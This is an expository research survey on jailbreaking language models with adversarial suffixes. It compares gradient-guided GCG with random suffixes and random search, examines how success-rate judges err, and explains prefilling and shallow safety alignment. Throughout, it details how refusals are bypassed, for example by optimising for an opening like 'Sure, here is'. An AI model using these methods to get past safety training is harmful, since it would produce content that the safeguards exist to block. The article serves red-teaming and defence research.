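# Optimised adversarial suffixes and random suffixes in attacks on language models

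## Tokens, refusals and what counts as a successful suffix

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens appended to a request to change a language model's response. Researchers use these suffixes mainly to test safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that a model that refuses a plain request will often answer it when twenty tokens are added to the end. They built their suffixes by search, changing one token at a time and keeping the changes that helped. Researchers can also draw the tokens at random. How well random suffixes work, and how much search improves on them, depends on how models process text, how they learn to refuse, and how researchers define a successful attack.

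### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

Language models read and write tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of models from Meta that many of the experiments attack, has a vocabulary of 32,000. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ) is the probability that a given token follows the first n tokens, and the probability of a whole phrase of H tokens is a product:

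p(xₙ₊₁:ₙ₊H | x₁:ₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ) × p(xₙ₊₂ | x₁:ₙ₊₁) × … × p(xₙ₊H | x₁:ₙ₊H₋₁)

Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so people add their logarithms instead. Suppose a model, asked for a pancake recipe, opens with "Sure" with probability 0.5, then a comma with probability 0.2, then "here" with probability 0.1. The phrase has probability 0.01, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30, or about −4.6. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely phrases.

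Log-probabilities matter to an attacker because they show progress that isn't visible in the model's text. If a change to the suffix raises the probability of a phrase from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the model's written answer will almost certainly look the same as before, but the phrase's log-probability will have risen by 2.3.

An attacker who holds the model's weights can also compute gradients. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes slightly, such as when one pixel of an image is made a little brighter. Tokens can't be changed slightly, since nothing lies halfway between "cat" and "seven". Zou and colleagues therefore use a method from earlier work and write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a one at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The gradient with respect to that list gives a slope for all 32,000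 tokens at once, and a steep slope in the right direction marks a token that might help in that position. The slope is only an estimate of a swap's effect, because it describes a tiny change and a swap replaces the whole token, so the attacker still has to run the model on the changed string to check whether the swap helps.

### How a model comes to refuse

A freshly pretrained model imitates its training text, including a good deal of toxic text, and follows instructions poorly. Developers then fine-tune it on tasks phrased as instructions, and use human preferences between answers to train it towards the kind people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test suite for attacks and defences, describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines. The refusal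 tends to open with a stock apology and a statement that the model cannot help.

That opening is a sequence of tokens that safety training makes very likely after a harmful request, but other answers may still be possible. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. In their main test, none of the requests succeeded. When they sampled 100 answers to each, at the ordinary randomness setting of a popular program for running models, half of the requests produced at least one answer that a model judge counted as compliance. The 50% figure is uncertain because some of the sampled answers were incoherent or off the subject, and nobody had checked the judge against human labels. Still, the result fits their interpretation that training suppresses the unwanted answers without removing them.

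### Random suffixes, random search and gradient-guided search

In a chat product, the user controls only part of the text the model reads. The software puts the developer's instructions before the user's message and a marker after it to show where the answer should begin. An adversarial suffix is added to the end of the user's message, and the request before it is unchanged.

People confuse three ways of choosing the tokens, partly because all of them involve some chance. A random suffix is made by drawing every token blindly, and if it fails, the next draw starts from scratch. Random search and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) both use the model's response to earlier strings to choose the next one. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) use random search to improve a single suffix. They change a few neighbouring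 tokens at a random position and accept the change only if it raises the log-probability of an agreeable first word. GCG, the method of Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps, tests a random sample of them on the model and keeps the best.

With 20 positions and 32,000 choices at each, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates a step, which comes to 256,000 evaluations (runs of the model on one candidate), and no conceivable budget would cover more than a negligible fraction of the space. But only about 640,000 suffixes (20 × 31,999) are a single swap away from any given one, few enough to sample a meaningful share, and at most 20 swaps lead from any suffix to any other. How hard the problem is also depends on how common successful suffixes are and whether the score indicates which swaps lead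 towards them, both of which have to be found by experiment. If one suffix in a thousand worked, blind drawing would do very well in a space of any size, and if the score didn't indicate which swaps to make, a small neighbourhood would be no use.

### What the attacker can see

The methods an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. An attacker who has the weights, as with Llama or Google's Gemma models, can compute everything, including gradients. Some companies' interfaces return log-probabilities for at least the most likely next tokens, and Andriushchenko and colleagues could use these on OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. Log-probabilities are enough for random search, but GCG needs gradients. Anthropic's Claude models returned only text, which ruled out a direct search on log-probabilities, although a suffix found on another model may still work on them. Random suffixes need only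 text output. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) labels these three levels of access white-box, logprob and black-box on its public leaderboard.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that anyone who holds a model's weights could simply fine-tune the safety training away instead of attacking the model. They think an attacker who cannot see the parameters is more realistic. They also argue for limiting attackers by the number of model evaluations. Attacks on images are usually limited by how visible the tampering is, but that means little when no human inspects the input. They estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than a typical attack on an image classifier. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the attacker's computational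 budget is also reported.

### Attack success rate and its judges

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge decides that the model complied. The judge may be a person, another model or a simple rule. In 2023, it was often a rule that counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

The refusal-phrase rule can count a response as a successful attack when the model has only rambled, joked or repeated the question, and a string of odd tokens is the kind of input that might make it ramble. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak prompts and responses and took the majority verdict on each. They then added 100 benign examples that resemble harmful ones and compared six judges on all 300. The refusal-phrase rule matched the correct labels 56.0% of the time and counted 64.2% of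 the harmless responses as successful attacks. GPT-4 matched them 90.3% of the time and Llama-3-70B 90.7%, with false-positive rates of 10.0% and 11.6%. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller check on 100 responses, with 62.0% agreement for keywords and 92.0% for GPT-4.

Nguyen and colleagues show how this affects GCG's reported success. They ran the attack on 50 requests against three small open models and scored the results in three ways.

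| Judge | Llama 2, plain request | Llama 2, GCG | Vicuna, plain request | Vicuna, GCG | Qwen3, plain request | Qwen3, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 34% | 30% | 90% | 8% | 74% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 4% | 4% | 36% | 0% | 24% |
| Model judge | 0% | 18% | 24% | 34% | 0% | 28% |

On Vicuna, an open model with fairly light safety training, the same attack scores 90% or 34% depending on the judge. The plain-request columns show that, under the model judge, Vicuna already complied with 24% of the requests without an attack, so the suffixes added five successes out of fifty. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that a high success rate on requests that were never really harmful is not evidence of a broken safeguard.

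*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several model judges with 6,642 human labels on attack outputs and found the judges little better than chance. This need not contradict the 90% agreement above, because the samples differ. The human labellers saw only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes nearly all the plain refusals and leaves the hard cases. A judge that reliably tells refusals from answers may still be poor at telling real answers from imitations.

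People also disagree about where to draw that second line. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that varied with the request. An attempt was enough for weapons or hacking, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm. Using that rule, a single annotator found that GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3. Eight automated evaluators gave success rates from 1.9% to 7.7% for the same outputs. Llama 3 looked clearly more vulnerable than Llama 2 in one evaluator's results, while another's suggested the opposite.

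Those numbers differ sharply from older figures. Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model when they built a separate suffix for each request. Nguyen and colleagues got 34% with the lenient refusal-phrase rule, and Wan and colleagues got about 4%. The choice of judge can't explain most of the gap between Wan and colleagues' figure and the others, because their eight evaluators included a refusal-phrase rule and none of the eight gave a success rate above 7.7%. The rest of the gap must come from how each team made the suffixes and ran the model. For instance, Nguyen and colleagues ran half as many steps as Zou and colleagues.

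Smaller details of the setup also affect the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that response length alone can change a rate based on phrase matching by up to 30%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which the system prompt, the chat template and the attack budget all changed the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues list 100% rates for their own attacks beside older figures, which they mark as coming from different requests and sometimes a different judge. Rates from two papers can be compared only after checking the requests, the judge and the full prompt.

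The number of attempts needs special care with random suffixes. Most studies count a request as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, and Nguyen and colleagues note that a chance of 1% per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. With 90 random suffixes per request, a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks would report success on about 60% of requests even if the model had never complied. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports such a case, in which an attack that tries thousands of small variations of each request had the highest raw success rate in one comparison but the lowest after correction for false positives.

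### The view from early 2023

Early automatic attacks on text rarely succeeded, so the question of judges seldom came up. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used the two leading methods, ARCA and GBDA, to try to make Vicuna produce a short toxic phrase, with thirty tokens for the attack. The better method succeeded in at most 8% of cases, which could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak.

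To find out which, they tested the attacks on problems that they knew had solutions. After the word "Barack", the small model GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama", but the right words in front can make it produce a closing bracket instead. The team tried every possible string of preceding tokens, or a million random ones where there were too many to try, and used the rare continuations that turned up as targets. ARCA then found a working string in 11.1% of the tests and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they reached 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force scored 100% by construction, since each target was one it had already hit. The experiment shows that working strings existed and that the best search methods of the time usually missed them.

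Carlini and colleagues also attacked four models that accept images. They succeeded every time, because pixel values vary almost continuously and an attacker can adjust them in small steps along a gradient. Text seemed harder to attack because tokens are discrete, but they conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too.

Their paper appeared in June 2023, and GCG followed in July. Zou and colleagues wrote that the elements of their attack had all existed before in very similar forms. AutoPrompt, an older method, already used gradients to shortlist single-token swaps, but at each step it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there. GCG tested swaps anywhere in the suffix. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG forced Vicuna to output an exact harmful string 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

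## What random suffixes achieve without any search

GCG and AutoPrompt both search for their suffixes, so comparing them doesn't show how much of their success comes from the search. A string of odd tokens might disrupt a refusal no matter how the attacker picked it. Using random suffixes tests that possibility, because it puts the same kind of text in the same place without any search.

Some researchers draw one random suffix per request and judge the single answer. Others keep drawing new suffixes for the same request until one succeeds or they reach a set limit. Related attacks make random edits to the request itself, such as swapping letters or changing capitalisation. Unlike adding a suffix, these edits can garble the words that mark the request as harmful.

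### One blind draw per request

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, compared GCG with one random suffix per request on three open models. They mainly wanted to make GCG faster by predicting its gradients instead of computing them, and they added the random suffix to check whether arbitrary tokens would work just as well. They drew each of its tokens with equal probability from the model's vocabulary, excluding special tokens such as chat turn markers, and used the suffix without scoring it or trying another. GCG started from ten exclamation marks and ran for 25 steps, and the random suffix filled the same positions.

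The tests used 320 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. The models were Llama-2-7B (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025). The brackets in the table show 95% intervals, calculated by resampling the requests.

| Model and test set | One random suffix | GCG, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% (3.4 to 8.7) | 49.4% (44.1 to 54.7) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% (0 to 3.0) | 60.0% (50.0 to 70.0) |
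| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% (5.3 to 11.2) | 17.2% (13.1 to 21.6) |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% (2.0 to 11.0) | 21.0% (13.0 to 29.0) |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | below 4.4% | 5.0% (2.8 to 7.5) |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% |

The upper bound for the random suffix against Qwen3-4B on HarmBench is 4.4%. This is the score of the faster version of GCG developed by Ciosek and colleagues, who say the random suffix was substantially less effective.

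On Qwen2.5-3B, GCG succeeded on 158 of the 320 HarmBench requests and the random suffix on 19, a gap far too large to be chance. The gap on Llama 2 is smaller but still clear. Qwen3-4B is of little use for comparing the two methods, because GCG hardly worked on it either. The two results with no successes are less certain than their published intervals suggest. Those intervals have no width because resampling a hundred failures can only produce more failures, but a true success rate of 3% would still give no successes in 100 independent trials about one time in twenty.

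In these GCG runs, Ciosek and colleagues kept the default number of candidates per step but ran 25 steps instead of the usual 500. That is about 12,800 evaluations per request, compared with a single draw for the random suffix.

The experiment removes the whole search, so it can't show which part of the search matters. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes an attack on Vicuna that proposes token replacements at random but still uses the target loss to choose among them. It outperformed the original GCG by about 30% at producing chosen harmful strings. The attack also included other improvements to GCG, so the lead can't be attributed to random proposals. Still, an attacker can evidently do well with random tokens if there is a way to select the good ones.

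### The rate with no suffix

The success rate of a random suffix includes requests that the model would have answered anyway. Ciosek and colleagues do not report a rate for plain requests beside the results above, but one can be calculated from a different experiment in the same work. Before attacking the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, they removed the HarmBench requests to which the undisturbed model already gave a harmful answer. That left 294 of the 320 requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 280 for Llama 2, so the models must have complied with 26 (8.1%) and 40 (12.5%) plain requests, respectively.

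Both figures are higher than the rates for random suffixes, which were 5.9% and 8.1%. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, and settings may have varied between the experiments, but there is no sign that random tokens helped.

GCG's measured advantage also depends on whether it is compared with a random suffix or with no suffix. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 55 HarmBench requests, 29 more than the random suffix but only 15 more than no suffix. Using the random suffix as the baseline therefore makes the search's contribution look about twice as large. On Qwen2.5-3B the choice of baseline hardly matters, because GCG's 158 successes far exceed both baselines (19 and 26).

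### From one draw to many

One draw per request measures the average chance of success but not how that chance varies between requests. The 5.9% success rate on Qwen2.5-3B could mean that every request has a 5.9% chance with each new suffix, in which case 25 fresh draws per request would break 78% of the requests. It could also mean that 5.9% of the requests succeed with any suffix and the rest never do, in which case 25 draws would still break only 5.9%. The model answers a similar share of requests with no suffix, which makes the second explanation more plausible, but only repeated draws on the same requests could settle the question.

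The 78% comes from the formula for independent attempts. If each draw has a chance p of success, n draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, an attacker needs about 0.69/p draws for an even chance of success and about 3/p for a 95% chance. If one suffix in a thousand works on a request, those numbers are about 690 and 3,000. The table shows the chance of at least one success for several values of p. The last column is for as many random draws as GCG had evaluations in the comparison above.

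| Chance per draw | 25 draws | 500 draws | 12,800 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 4.9% | 72% |
| 0.001% | 0.025% | 0.5% | 12% |

A poor result from one random suffix per request doesn't show that random suffixes would fail with GCG's budget. If each suffix had a 0.01% chance of working, trying one on each of 100 requests would almost certainly produce no successes, but trying 12,800 on each would succeed for most of them.

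The formula applies to one request at a time. A test set contains easy and hard requests, and its overall success rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts from the average p. Suppose that 10 requests out of 100 have a 41% chance per draw and the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average is 5%, but the success rate soon falls behind what a uniform 5% would give:

| Draws per request | If every request had a 5% chance | With 10 easy and 90 hard requests |
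|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 25 | 72% | 30% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% |

The easy requests succeed within the first few draws, and further draws on them add nothing to the success rate. By the 25th draw, nearly all the requests that have not yet succeeded have a 1% chance each per draw. If a request has probability p of succeeding on each draw, its chance of succeeding at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This function is concave in p when n is greater than one, so an extra percentage point of p helps a hard request more than an easy one. The average of the function across requests is therefore never higher than its value at the average p, and the two are equal only when all the requests are equally hard.

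### Five hundred draws against a classifier

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, allowed many more blind draws. They attacked language models they had fine-tuned as classifiers, for example to label film reviews as positive or negative. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct label into a wrong one. Their random attack, RandomToken, replaces all ten suffix tokens with random ones up to 500 times and stops as soon as the label changes. The method comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which also allows it many more iterations than GCG because each one takes much less compute. He and colleagues gave GCG ten rounds of 128 candidates, or 1,280 evaluations.

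The tests used 100 film reviews on each of three classifiers, first with no defence and then after several kinds of training against attacks. One kind of training, R2D2, trains the classifier on a growing pool of suffixes found by GCG.

| Classifier | No defence, random | No defence, GCG | R2D2, random | R2D2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 97% | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98% | 99% | 7% | 35% |
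| Pythia-1.4B | 73% | 97% | 5% | 19% |

Drawing suffixes at random nearly matches GCG on two of the undefended classifiers, and a low success rate per draw is enough to do this. If all reviews were equally easy to flip, a chance of about 0.5% per draw would flip 93% of them within 500 draws. The same calculation gives a chance of about 0.02% per draw for the R2D2-trained Llama classifier. Because reviews differ in difficulty, the true average chances are higher than these estimates.

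After R2D2 training, random suffixes almost stop working on the Llama classifier, while GCG still succeeds on 58% of the reviews. A developer who tested this defence only with random suffixes would think it much stronger than it is. With the defence that He and colleagues propose, by contrast, random suffixes flipped 38% of the labels on the Qwen classifier and GCG flipped only 26%. He and colleagues suggest that the random suffixes exploited a bias towards calling negative reviews positive, which GCG had not fully exposed. GCG's short search may also have contributed, since in ten rounds it makes at most ten single-token swaps along one path, whereas RandomToken tries up to 500 unrelated strings.

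With the Pythia classifier, random suffixes succeeded on 55% of spam-detection examples and GCG on 96%. On an artificial password-checking task with the same classifier, both succeeded on 92%. This equals the classifier's accuracy on the unaltered examples, so both attacks probably flipped every prediction that was originally correct. The password inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, and He and colleagues point out that adding ten tokens changes them much more than it changes an email or a review.

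These results don't carry over directly to safety-trained chat models. An attack on a two-label classifier only has to flip the label, whereas an attack on a chat model has to make it start answering a request it would normally refuse and then continue coherently, perhaps for hundreds of tokens. He and colleagues leave attacks on open-ended generation to future work.

### Longer random strings

*Rethinking the Intermediate Features in Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how the number of tokens affects attacks on VIMA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from instructions in text and images. The tokens came before the instruction, and an attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task. The number of random tokens had little effect on the success rate, which suggests that they don't disrupt the model by sheer quantity. The paper's own attack, which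 searches for tokens that disturb the model's internal signals, rose from 33.83% success with 10 tokens to 68.75% with 48, because extra tokens give the search more to adjust.

With 25 tokens, random prefixes averaged 20.79% over 13 tasks and GCG prefixes averaged 35.26%, but results varied widely between tasks. On the task that Zhao and colleagues used to search for the GCG prefix, random tokens scored 0.67% and GCG 32.44%. On an object-twisting task, random tokens scored 84.67% and GCG 76.67%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the robot failed with no prefix, so the 84.67% may mostly reflect failures that would have happened anyway. If so, the 20.79% average also exaggerates the effect of random tokens.

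### Random edits to the request

Random changes to the prompt can also work on chat models when the attacker makes several attempts and isn't limited to a suffix. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied these changes, called random augmentations, on 17 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They also varied the type of augmentation, the model's size, its defences and the randomness with which it picks tokens. They found that just 25 augmentations per prompt could significantly improve the chances of getting past safety training.

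For an attack to have an even chance of succeeding within 25 independent attempts, each attempt must succeed about 2.7% of the time. At 0.1% per attempt, all 25 would almost always fail. The result from Vega and colleagues suggests that, for many requests, the models' refusals were already close to failing under small random changes. This result doesn't establish the rate for random suffixes, because editing the request may hide its meaning from the model in a way that adding tokens to the end does not.

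By 2026, researchers were also randomising larger parts of an attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares random combinations of ready-made attack components with combinations that experts put together. The components can occupy different parts of the model's input, such as the earlier conversation or the results of tool calls. Expert guidance raised the success rate on every susceptible model. Across ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a type of harm, the order of the weak spots was nearly the same under both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Ten pairings from two models are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that random trials can find weak spots with little effort, even if a guided attack then exploits them more successfully.

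### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test of search against chance gives both methods the same number of evaluations. Neither of the comparisons between random suffixes and GCG did so. Ciosek and colleagues allowed one random draw against about 12,800 GCG candidates, and He and colleagues allowed 500 against 1,280. For a chat model, even equal numbers of evaluations can require unequal amounts of computation. GCG scores a candidate in a single run of the model, by checking how likely the target phrase has become. A random suffix can be judged only after the model has written an answer, which takes one run per token. At 200 tokens an answer, 12,800 draws would take about 2.6 million runs, although each run can reuse much of the computation from the one before. Classifiers avoid this problem because they produce a label in one run.

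The suffixes should also have the same length. In Zhao and colleagues' results, more tokens helped the search but did little for random strings, so the gap between the two would be smaller at 10 tokens than at 48. Request length also matters if a ten-token suffix disturbs a short request more than a long one.

The same judge should score a similar number of answers from each method. An attacker who runs GCG may submit only the answer to the final suffix, while 500 random suffixes produce 500 answers, each of which the judge could misjudge. Human checks on the apparent successes would catch most of these errors.

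The last requirement is the success rate with no suffix, measured over as many attempts as the random suffix gets. Most chat models pick their tokens with some randomness, so repeating a plain request gives the model new chances to comply. With 100 plain attempts, Nguyen and colleagues got Llama 2 to comply with half of their requests. If 100 random suffixes had achieved the same rate, they would have added nothing. Experimenters can remove this variation by making the model always pick its most likely token. A plain request then gets the same answer every time, and any difference in results between random suffixes comes from the suffixes.

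## The score that guides the search

A refusal looks much the same whether a random suffix nearly worked or had no effect, so the attacker has no reason to keep any part of a failed suffix. Search methods therefore need a number that ranks failed suffixes. Most use the probability that the model will begin its answer with a phrase agreeing to the request.

### The target loss

GCG's score is the target loss, the negative log-probability of a chosen opening. If x₁:ₙ is everything the model reads, including the request and the suffix, and x* marks the H tokens of the opening, Zou and colleagues define the loss as

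L(x₁:ₙ) = −log p(x*ₙ₊₁:ₙ₊H | x₁:ₙ)

The probability of a phrase is a product, so its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

L(x₁:ₙ) = −log p(x*ₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ) − log p(x*ₙ₊₂ | x₁:ₙ, x*ₙ₊₁) − … − log p(x*ₙ₊H | x₁:ₙ, x*ₙ₊₁:ₙ₊H₋₁)

To compute the score, the attacker places the target opening after the prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each token in the opening. Each probability after the first is calculated with the earlier target tokens already in place, even if the model would almost never have produced them.

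Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for poems, and the target is "Sure, here is a haiku". The table gives invented probabilities for two suffixes.

| Target token | Probability, suffix A | Loss, suffix A | Probability, suffix B | Loss, suffix B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| , | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| here | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
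| a | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| haiku | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Whole phrase | 0.00003 | 10.46 | 0.006 | 5.16 |

The model will nearly always refuse with either suffix, because "Sure" is still far less likely than the first word of an apology. An attacker who saw only the answers would treat A and B as equal failures. But the loss shows that B makes the target phrase 200 times more likely, so a search would keep B and change it further.

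An attacker could also detect a difference this large by sampling a few hundred answers per suffix, but would need tens of thousands to detect a smaller improvement, such as a rise in the chance of "Sure" from 0.01% to 0.02%. Computing the loss gives both figures in one run per suffix.

### Why an agreeable opening leads to compliance

The target loss measures only the first few words of an answer, but the attacker wants the rest. Zou and colleagues assumed that the model would probably go on to answer the request once an agreeable opening was the most likely one. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the output, which probably explains why this works.

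They put 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then tested the base versions, which had received no safety training, with a refusal written into the start of each answer. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal, so safety training could make a model look safe merely by teaching it to start one.

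To check whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured how much each chat model's next-token probabilities differed from its base version's (the KL divergence) at every token of a set of harmful answers. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later, so a chat model that has got past its usual refusal behaves much like the base model. When the team wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer into Llama 2's output, the model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens the rate was 57.0%.

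Some companies' interfaces have let users write the start of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured its effect on Anthropic's Claude models by testing the same prompt with and without an agreeable opening. With one attempt per request, the opening raised the success rate from 0% to 96% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 2% to 98% on Claude 3 Sonnet. On Claude 2.1, the rate rose only from 0% to 14%.

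Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness to the training data. People don't naturally write examples in which an answer starts to comply and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more mathematical explanation. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts its later tokens with confidence. Confidently predicted tokens produce small gradients in training, so most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal. Their proof assumes that the model is nearly certain of the later tokens, but the probabilities they measured in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5, so the proof describes an idealised version of the effect. *Rethinking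 Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the influence of early tokens on every later prediction, which means the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the training loss. Under both accounts, learning concentrates on the early tokens, so observing this pattern doesn't favour either one.

### What happens when developers train deeper

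If the target loss is useful because training is shallow, deeper training should weaken GCG. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 256 artificial examples in which the answer is harmful for up to 100 tokens and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
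| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, requests from HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The drop in GCG's success supports the explanation, but prefilling's success dropped much more. One reason may be that the training examples closely resembled a prefilling attack. Another may be that a suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes its answer, so it can affect later tokens as well as the opening. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

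Other training methods also change the model's behaviour beyond the opening of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made unsafe tokens less likely throughout the answer. Its average suppression score between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, and the models resisted prefilling better. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, the difference from the base model on safety data stayed high well past the opening.

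*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation and commit to a decision before it replies. Training changed the model's probabilities mostly during the assessment and around the decision. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, which suggests that an attacker who could control the decision would have a new target phrase.

Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and found that models could continue from it harmfully, even after many tokens of refusing. This attack requires control over the model's output, which someone who can only add a suffix doesn't have, but it shows that an answer can also turn harmful after its opening. An attacker who works through the prompt targets the opening because its probability is easy to measure.

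### A whole phrase or a single token

The attacker also has to decide how much of the answer to specify. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but saw two problems. It would prescribe one answer when many others might be more likely, and it would fit only one request, whereas they wanted suffixes that work on many.

At the other extreme, a target of one agreeable word, such as "Sure", specifies too little. A suffix could make "Sure" very likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead, which would give a low loss without the model answering the request. Zou and colleagues therefore chose a phrase that agrees and then repeats the request, as "Sure, here is a haiku" does. A suffix that changed the subject would score badly on "haiku".

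Andriushchenko and colleagues nevertheless used only the first token, usually "Sure", in their random search. This worked partly because they also placed the request inside a long hand-written prompt that told the model how to begin and asked it to stay on the subject. The prompt partly replaced the rest of the target phrase that GCG uses. Other agreeable words, such as "certainly", worked no better. One model needed a different prompt, built around an example answer, so they changed the target to "Step" to match.

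An attacker can also score a one-token target with less information from a company's interface. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but Andriushchenko and colleagues could often write a prompt that brought "Sure" into the top 20. To score a whole phrase, an attacker needs the probability of each later token given the ones before it. This is easy to get with the model's weights but harder through an interface that doesn't let users write part of the answer.

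### When the score improves and the attack fails

A suffix can make "Sure" a likely first word without producing a harmful answer, as Andriushchenko and colleagues found when they varied suffix length on Gemma-7B, giving each search 1,000 iterations. Both the average log-probability of "Sure" and the success rate were highest at about 25 tokens and lower for much shorter or longer suffixes. Suffixes of 60 tokens had the lowest success rate but not the lowest log-probability. With very long suffixes, the model often said "Sure" but then answered an unrelated request, so the judge found nothing harmful in the response.

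Longer suffixes also scored worse, even though they give the search more tokens to adjust and so should allow a better result. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search. The experiment covers one model and a small budget, so the best length may differ for other models or larger budgets.

*AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) examines more directly how well the loss predicts success. GCG normally submits only the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun kept every candidate it had tried, including those it had rejected, and tested them all on 30 requests. On Llama 2, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 20% of the requests, but at least one candidate worked for 77%. On Vicuna, the lowest-loss suffix worked for 93%, and at least one candidate worked for 100%. Among the candidates for one request to Llama 2, suffixes with lower loss worked more often, but some low-loss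 suffixes failed and many with higher loss succeeded.

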